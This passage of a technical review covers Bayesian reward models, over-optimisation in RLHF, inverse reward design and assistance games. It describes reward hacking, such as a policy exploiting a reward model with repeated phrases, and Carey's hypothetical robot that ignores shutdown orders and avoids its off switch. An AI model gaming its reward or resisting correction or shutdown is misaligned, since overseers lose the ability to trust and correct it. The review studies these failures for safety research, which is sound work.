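Over-optimisation happens when a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its replies falls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. When asked to name a company that gives back to the community, an over-trained model produced a string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and quality". The reward model used to train it scored this reply 7.1, while a larger reward model scored it −0.9.

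Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

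Best-of-*n* sampling moves the policy away from the original model by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 replies, and then decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

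Simple random error can't explain the decline. Under the shrinkage formula above, a higher score always means a higher expected reward, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. The proxies must therefore make larger or more systematic errors on some kinds of reply than on others. Uncertainty estimates could help if they can identify those replies.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the rewards of different replies are independent, with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain over the original policy is at most

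σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and a generous budget, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 37 per cent. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

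The ceiling applies no matter how we fit the reward model, so adding a measure of uncertainty can't raise it. But the proof assumes that nobody used information about the rewards to choose the comparisons, so it doesn't cover a system that picks each comparison based on earlier answers.

### How to estimate the uncertainty

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, and measure uncertainty by how much their scores differ. This multiplies the computation needed for an already large network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) avoids most of the extra computation by giving one shared network several final layers, and it uses the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims for an estimate that developers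 could add to any reward model they have already trained.

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights, whose variance is 1 divided by the curvature of the log posterior at that point. We can check it on the earlier example, in which one person chose reply A over reply B and, with a standard normal prior, the most probable reward gap *g* was 0.40. The curvature there is

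σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) + 1 = 1.24

where σ is the logistic function, so the standard deviation is 1/√1.24, or 0.90. This gives a one in three chance that B is really better, the same as the full posterior. If 90 people out of 100 choose A, the standard deviation falls to 0.29.

For a neural network, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is too large to compute for a language model. Researchers therefore apply the method to a small part of the network. Yang and colleagues use low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original network fixed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses only the final layer, which has about 512 weights.

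A Bayesian last layer treats the rest of the network as a fixed way of turning a reply into a list of features, *z*. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and only the weights are uncertain. In the simplified form tested in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several methods from ETH Zurich, the standard deviation of a reply's reward is

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

where H adds up the products of the feature differences in every comparison, plus a constant for the prior. Suppose there are two features and the constant is 1. In 100 comparisons, the replies differed by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. The weight on the first then has a standard deviation of 0.10, while the weight on the second still has its prior value of 1. This would expose the problem of the passenger whose comparisons never varied the smoothness of the ride. It works only if the network's features include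 smoothness in the first place.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating, for example, an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Its method, Preference EKF, estimates a network's weights instead of a position and treats each answer as a measurement. It trains the network briefly, finds the 200 directions in which the weights moved most, and keeps a normal distribution over positions along only those directions. For a network with 5,000 weights, this shrinks the covariance table from 25 million entries to 40,000. The filter also updates on only the newest answer, while the methods the paper compares it with retrain on all the answers so far.

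*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that, without retraining, infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in its input.

### Does caution prevent over-optimisation?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

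| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 7, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Nonsense that all five overrate | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks the first kind of nonsense above the sound answer, but the two cautious rules don't. No rule can detect the second kind, because the models all give it similar scores.

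Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, itself trained on human preferences, to supply the labels and measure the results. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 replies, ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. They found no over-optimisation when they used the cautious rules.

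Plain averaging brought gains of similar size, although it over-optimised when the labels were noisy. So much of the benefit probably came from a better estimate of the mean, as the theory suggests, and caution mattered most when the data were poor.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell noticeably.

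The five models started from the same pretrained network and saw the same data, so we would expect them to share some errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues examined such shared errors in 2023 and found that optimisation could exploit all the members of an ensemble at once, as Yang and colleagues report. They also found that ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining run, according to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, but pretraining costs far more than fitting a reward model.

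Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation in nearly the same set-up, with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a gold model as the judge. With a single reward model, best-of-*n* sampling over-optimised at large *n*. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation or the variance improved results considerably, and the penalties grew as the policy moved further from the original model, as they should. They tested the penalties only with best-of-*n* sampling, which chooses among replies that the original model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can push a policy to write things that the original model almost never would.

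*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward itself instead of adding a penalty. A reply's reward is a sum of weighted factors. Neither the factors nor the weights can be negative, and the priors push most of them towards zero. This is meant to keep a few meaningful factors and remove superficial ones, such as length.

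The model predicted held-out preferences better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma network, accuracy rose from 68.8 to 74.2 per cent on data similar to the training set and from 64.5 to 72.5 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It also beat an ensemble on both tests. On comparisons where the worse reply was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

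The evidence that it produces better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with it and gave them eight standard tests. They report average improvements of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but averaging the eight individual scores gives improvements of 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5 comes from gains of 39 points on a trivia test and 17 on a reading test. On the second model, four of the five rival methods had a higher average.

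Duan and colleagues also asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of replies, which makes this one of the few studies with a human check on the final policy. The experts preferred the new policy 51 per cent of the time and the model before this training 31 per cent, with the rest tied. Because the comparison was with that earlier model, it can't show that the Bayesian reward model is better than an ordinary one. Sparsity may also explain more of the accuracy gains than uncertainty does.

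### Does it help to choose the comparisons?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with real human judgements. They took the summary comparisons that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had collected, hid the answers, and let a system choose 4,096 to reveal. At each step the system drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one by one of three rules: the least confident prediction, the greatest disagreement in an ensemble, or the highest score from a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. None of the rules did significantly better than picking at random.

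To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human answers and used it as a labeller whose true probabilities they knew. They could then check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it may also remove the disagreement that researchers would use to choose those comparisons.

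Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got a much better result with a simulated rater. The rater was a reward model built on Google's Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons, and it chose between replies at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. For each prompt, the much smaller Gemini Nano generated 100 replies, and the system picked two for the rater to compare. The system learned its own reward model from these comparisons. This model had ten small networks on top of a fixed language model, and a training penalty kept each network near its own random starting point so that the networks stayed different.

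The best method tested was double Thompson sampling. The system picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the reply that network scores highest, then keeps picking networks until it gets a different reply. Suppose there are 100 candidate replies, and six networks score reply A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest. The system will compare A with B about 71 per cent of the time, and the other 97 replies will hardly ever appear. It therefore mostly compares replies that might be the best.

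Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that the system reached after 30,000 comparisons chosen in the usual way. A method that used the predicted rewards but no uncertainty performed between the two. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain answer worked very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept refining the scores of replies that it already had good reason to reject. Information gain had the same weakness in Boutilier's seven-outcome problem, where the most informative question couldn't change the decision.

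The lack of diversity from sharing a pretrained model can't fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, since Dwaracherla and colleagues' ten networks shared even more. The tasks also differed. Gleave and Irving chose among 16 existing pairs and measured accuracy on every kind of comparison, including those between two poor summaries. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose among 100 new replies and judged success by the best reply the system could find. Their simulated rater followed the response model exactly, which people don't. Zhao and Jun's rule also improved accuracy on human comparisons, which suggests that the choice of comparisons can matter with real labels when the rule suits the aim.

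Unlike people, a simulated rater also never struggles with a hard question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a system choosing many questions at once may choose near-duplicates.

Cercola and colleagues' method, Bayesian RLHF, combines a Laplace approximation of the reward model's last layer with a rule similar to double Thompson sampling for choosing which replies to compare. The first reply in each pair is the best one under a reward function drawn from the posterior. The second is either another strong reply or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. In the language test, the reward model was built from a network with 70 million parameters, and the preferences came from PairRM, an existing reward model, instead of people.

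With 1,400 comparisons, the method raised the reward model's accuracy from 56.1 per cent under ordinary RLHF to 59.7 per cent, averaged over three runs. With 3,500, it raised accuracy from 54.9 to 63.5 per cent in a single run. All five settings of the method beat ordinary RLHF in both tests, which is encouraging. However, the first test measured accuracy on 500 comparisons, so each run has a random error of about two points, and ordinary RLHF did slightly worse with more than twice the data. The language test mainly measured the reward model's agreement with PairRM, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the better reward model would write better replies.

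Preference EKF tests that last step in simulated robotics instead of language. Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 comparisons in each of 12 control tasks, using the Bradley-Terry model to generate answers from the true rewards. Their filter predicted unseen answers as well as or better than four other Bayesian methods, and it trained about five times as fast as an ensemble. Of the rules for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

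But when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, every method gave similar results, equal to or slightly worse than training on the true reward, so better predictions of the answers made little difference to the final behaviour. They also tried labels from a crowd of human annotators, and none of the methods fitted those labels well. They blame the normal distribution in their filter, which has a single peak and can't represent several groups of people who want different things.

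In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to find the best policy directly. Their algorithm draws two hypotheses from the posterior, each consisting of a reward function and a model of how the world responds. It works out the best policy under each, then gets feedback on which of the two resulting trajectories is better. An approximate version did better than existing methods in simulations and in image generation. Yet they say it is infeasible in practice to improve a reward model by choosing comparisons one at a time, because developers collect preferences in fixed batches. They therefore start from a batch of existing answers and add only a few new ones.

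The experiments on choosing language-model comparisons all used a fixed number of answers, so they did not test whether developers could use a posterior to decide when to stop paying for more. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program used one to decide when to stop questioning patients.

### Are the uncertainty estimates any good?

A reward model is calibrated if the replies it gives a 70 per cent chance of winning win 70 per cent of the time. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on calibration and accuracy: an ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. The tests used existing preference datasets, at least one of which contains AI judgements, and networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

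Each of the four methods gives a range of plausible rewards for every reply, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two replies don't overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer scored best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. Calibration was similar for all four methods.

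The model that training started from mattered more than the uncertainty method. The last-layer method and the ensemble of small networks, which both keep the language model fixed, did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general one. Most earlier studies had used general models. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being overconfident.

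The comparison also highlights that members of an ensemble can give very different scores while making identical predictions. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two replies' scores matters, so a member that scores them 1 and 2 makes the same prediction as one that scores them 11 and 12. Their scores still differ by 10, which can be mistaken for high uncertainty. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* avoid this with a training penalty that keeps scores centred near zero.

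*RewardUQ* doesn't include any reinforcement learning, and good calibration doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty estimates. Gleave and Irving's reward models were well calibrated, but their disagreement barely predicted their errors. This is because a 50 per cent prediction can mean two different things. Suppose two reward models each give a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B. The first has learned that people are evenly divided. The second gives equal probability to everyone preferring A and everyone preferring B. Both are equally accurate about one person, but the first predicts that two people will agree half the time, while the second predicts that they will always agree. Asking someone which reply they prefer would therefore improve only the second model's predictions.

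Dwaracherla and colleagues checked for this difference by scoring predictions of several answers together. Their ensemble was no better than a single network at predicting one answer at a time, but much better at predicting several together.

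## Can a written reward be treated as evidence about what people want?

A system can build a posterior over rewards from a reward the designer wrote as well as from comparisons, because even a wrong reward gives some information about the designer's goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

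In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only maps with grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a weight of zero and drives through it if that is the shortest route.

### Reading a reward in context

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that work well in the environment she is thinking of. If her true reward is *r*, the probability that she writes *r̃* is

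P(r̃ | r) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the average true reward of the behaviour that *r̃* produces in that environment, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. This is Luce's formula for choices from a list, which here contains every reward she could have written.

Suppose Alice can either include a penalty for grass in her reward or leave it out, and β is 1. With the penalty, the robot takes a dirt path across her map, and without it, the robot cuts across the grass. If Alice minds grass, the dirt path is better by 2. If she doesn't, it is worse by 2 because it takes longer. She would include the penalty 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. If we start by giving the two cases equal probability and then see the penalty in her reward, the probability that she minds grass rises to 0.88.

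Alice's map has no lava, so the robot's behaviour there is worth the same whether she hates lava or loves it. Her reward is therefore equally likely under every hypothesis about lava, and seeing it doesn't change our beliefs about lava.

We turn e^(βV) into a probability by dividing it by its sum over every reward Alice could have written, but finding V for each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of alternative rewards or find the behaviour that Alice's reward produces on her map and proceed as if she had demonstrated it β times. The second method turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

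### Keeping the robot out of the lava

A robot can be uncertain about the reward for lava and still enter it. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, its mean is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward behaves like one that takes the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw sample rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case among them.

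Which route has the best worst case depends on where we set each reward function's zero. Suppose route A beats route B by 3 under one reward and loses to it by 1 under another. If we set B's reward to zero under both, A's worst case is −1, so we choose B. If we set A's reward to zero instead, B's worst case is −3, so we choose A. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to a reward function shifts every route's average equally. The researchers tried three reference points for the zero, and the average behaviour on the training map worked best. It makes an uncertain robot stick to what is familiar.

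They tested the method in simulated grid worlds. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava made up 5 per cent of the test map. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. In both versions, a robot that treated the reward as evidence avoided the lava better than one that took the reward literally.

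In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw readings for each square and no lava detector. It did about as well as before when the researchers fitted Alice's reward directly to the readings. When the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

No human designers took part in the experiments. In the simpler versions, a program picked the written rewards at random, and in the harder one the researchers set them to 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experiments therefore didn't test whether real designers make the kind of mistake the method assumes.

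The robot's caution would also make it avoid a pot of gold, because gold is as unfamiliar to it as lava. A prior that unfamiliar things are more often harmful than useful would keep it out of the lava without a worst-case rule, but someone would have to supply that prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the best use of the posterior to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

### One response model for many kinds of evidence

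Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to many other things people do. To interpret an action, we need to know which options the person was choosing from, and we need a rule, ψ, that turns each option into robot behaviour. Then

P(person chooses c) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of e^(β r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′)

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
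|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
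| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | What the reward produces in the training environment |

The interpretation of a written reward depends heavily on what else the person could have written. A robot told "do not go into the water" can obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

The number of alternatives also affects how much we learn. Suppose one hypothesis gives a certain path 2 more points of reward than any other, while a second gives all paths the same reward. We start out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, and β is 1. If the person picks this path over one other, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.64. If they demonstrate it when they could have shown any of 100 paths, the probability rises to 0.87. But if the arm was too stiff to show more than two of those paths, the probability should have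 risen only to 0.64, and 0.87 is too confident. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk, which is greatest when nobody has listed the options.

With a shared response model, a robot can combine a written reward, a few comparisons and a push by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the true reward. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations gave the most information at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

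They also suggest treating a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm probably thinks the robot's plan is very bad. But if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Repairing a reward and filling its gaps

Inverse reward design needs a prior over reward functions, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue can be hard for people to provide. Their method, which uses comparisons to correct a written reward, needs only one initial estimate of the reward function.

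Suppose a written traffic reward gives 10 points to a run in which cars block the on-ramp and 6 to an ordinary run, but a person prefers the ordinary run. The method mostly lowers the score of the blocked run rather than raising the score of the ordinary one. This suits rewards that score some behaviour too highly, a flaw that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe accounts for most known cases of reward hacking.

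They tested the method on four tasks with faulty rewards. A reward for setting pandemic rules left out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the policy kept restrictions high even when infections were low. An insulin reward put saving money ahead of the patient's health. The others were the traffic reward based on average speed and a reward for watering tomatoes in a grid world, where stepping on a sprinkler made dry tomatoes look watered.

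After two rounds of repair, the policies were substantially better than those from every alternative method, except in the traffic task, where a method that learned the reward from scratch did equally well. The advantage depended on both the choice of questions and how the method adjusts the scores. Even with a random reference policy for the comparisons, the method matched or beat the alternatives. But these results are averages of only three runs with simulated answers. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

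In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) focus on what earlier teaching did not settle. They start from demonstrations instead of a written reward, but demonstrations can have similar gaps. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay no attention to how close the cup gets to a person.

Their system sorts the task's features into those whose weights it learned well from the demonstrations, those whose weights it learned poorly, and those that are irrelevant. It then builds a prior that keeps what it learned about the first group, treats any weight as equally plausible for the second, and puts the weights of the third near zero. Distance to the person falls in the second group, so the system treats it the way inverse reward design treats lava. When the robot chooses questions by information gain, it tends to ask the user to compare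 routes that differ in this distance. It can also tell the user to concentrate on this feature.

In simulations with a robot arm, the new prior improved on the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of gaps. Its largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task with and without the new prior and the explanations. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. People's answers are better evidence than simulated ones, but the researchers told the participants which four objectives to pursue and gave the robot a correct list of the gaps. The study shows that people can communicate a goal they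 have been given, which may be easier than working out what they want.

Telling people what to focus on also has a drawback. In simulations with one gap, the benefit of the explanations peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Changing the setting of the questions can also expose gaps. *CRED* designs an environment for each question, for example by turning grass into gravel on an imagined map. In experiments that included a user study, it learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods.

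### Letting a person decide

A system can also keep learning about the reward while it acts. In an assistance game, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where *s* is the state and a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions. The parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows it, but the machine starts with only a prior and has to learn from what the person does. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). If we fix how the person behaves, the machine faces a POMDP, the same kind of model that Boutilier used for interviews.

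In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a very small assistance game. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the person does. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

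The gain of 0.6 is the value of information from the person's decision. The mean is enough to choose between acting and stopping, just as mean utilities were enough to choose a prenatal test. Uncertainty matters here because the robot has a chance to learn more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result requires the person's decision to depend on what the action is worth. If the off switch worked at random, deferring would never be better than both alternatives.

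Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2e = 0.6 − 1.4e

This falls below zero when *e* is more than about 0.43, and the robot should then switch itself off. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
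|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.020 |

If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as the action's value rises. P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore most attractive when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend closely on what the action is worth. Neither condition holds for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

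In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot defer more but choose worse actions, especially when it had many to choose from.

### Confident and wrong

A robot whose confidence is justified does little harm when it stops deferring. A robot that is 99 per cent sure, and right 99 times in 100, loses only 0.02 per action by not consulting a perfect person. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot may be confident because of a mistake in its program.

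Suppose a programming error leaves the possibility of harm out of the robot's prior, so it assumes the action must be worth either 1 or 0.5. When the person tries to stop it, the robot can only infer that the person has made a mistake, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The robot still rates acting above stopping, however many times the person repeats the order.

In Carey's example, one action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the robot assign +54 to the harmful outcome. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, and can never gain more than 2, so they would be better off without the robot.

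If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can tell it to take the safe alternative and shut it down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the robot can avoid situations where the shutdown switch works.

Carey considers two ways to remove the robot's incentive to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down when it should be working. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit.

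*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether deference based on uncertainty is a strength or a flaw. Smitha Milli and colleagues defended such deference in 2017 by proving that a robot with the correct posterior does at least as well, on average, when it departs from a person's orders as when it obeys them. They also proposed a safeguard for robots whose model might be wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, then checks how well its model predicts those orders. Carey replies that a safeguard against some errors leaves the robot exposed to others. For example, an error that affects only emergencies won't show up if no emergency occurs during the trial period.

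*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if it can infer the person's hidden values with certainty, knows everything the person has observed, and controls whether it shuts down, and if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. This answers the claim that CIRL agents can't be safe to switch off, but the first condition means the agent has already learned the person's values. Carey is concerned with what happens when that learning fails.

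Another response is to stop relying on a single reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which agents can shut themselves down or tamper with their own reward. It proves that no single reward function, summed over time, can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across this class of problems. It proposes using separate rewards in strict order, with safety first, so the task reward can't outweigh a safety requirement. This protects against errors in the task reward, but designers still have to write the safety rewards correctly.

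### An assistant with 10^400 possible goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400. A person wants to build a particular house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. They gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

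If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should wait until *p* is above one half. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly on this task. Most of its actions early in training were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, then chooses what to do by using these predictions to search through possible futures.

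The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 runs with houses that hadn't appeared in training. A program trained to imitate people played the human.

| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero also worked with real people. It significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained through an equivalent of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

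These results counter the complaint that assistance games work only in toy problems, but not Carey's objection. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant had trained on goals similar to those in the test. A person who wanted something very different from a house would be a harder test.

### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models with assistance games instead of RLHF, which they say discourages clarifying questions because it rewards highly rated single replies. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a reply is worth 1 if it fits the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. Answering the more likely meaning immediately is worth 0.6 on average. If the time and effort a clarifying question takes from the user subtracts 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9. But people who rate only the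 first reply may prefer a complete answer to a question, and training on their ratings then encourages the model to guess.

Researchers can also use language models to find out what people want before training a policy. In their work on lockdowns, insulin and driving, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use one language model as a facilitator to question a stakeholder about the objectives people might have, and they take the reward's features from that conversation. Each comparison is between two imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features. For example, one might have few critical cases under a strict lockdown and the other more critical cases under a looser one.

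Producing these comparisons doesn't require trying out a half-trained policy on real patients or drivers. However, a second language model played the stakeholder in the experiments. In one set of tests, a language model also answered the comparisons, guided by a written description of the goal, so the description served as evidence about the reward, much like Alice's formula.

The researchers compared each reward's ranking of sample runs with the true reward's ranking, scoring 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They used descriptions like those a careful person might write. For an insulin reward that put the patient's health first, the reward a language model wrote directly scored 0.27, and the one learned from comparisons scored 0.85. For a reward that favoured strict lockdowns, the scores were 0.68 and 0.74. Learning from comparisons did worse than direct writing for one of the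 two driving rewards and always required many more calls to the language model.

The method also did well when a formula based on the true reward supplied the answers, but that test was less demanding because the researchers had fitted the formula to the same 500 runs they used for scoring. They have not yet tested the method with human stakeholders, who might struggle to compare outcomes that could never happen.

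## What can people's answers not reveal?

Every method so far compares people's answers with the answers that each possible reward predicts. This fails if several rewards predict the same answers, if the response model is wrong about how people answer, or if people have no settled preference until somebody asks.

### A free constant for every prompt

Adding the same constant to two rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry prediction of which reply a person will prefer. In RLHF, people compare only replies to the same prompt, so we could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt and fit their answers equally well. If the best poem scores 2 and the best reply to a medical question scores 5, we can't conclude that the medical reply is better, because adding 10 to every poem's score would be consistent with the same comparisons.

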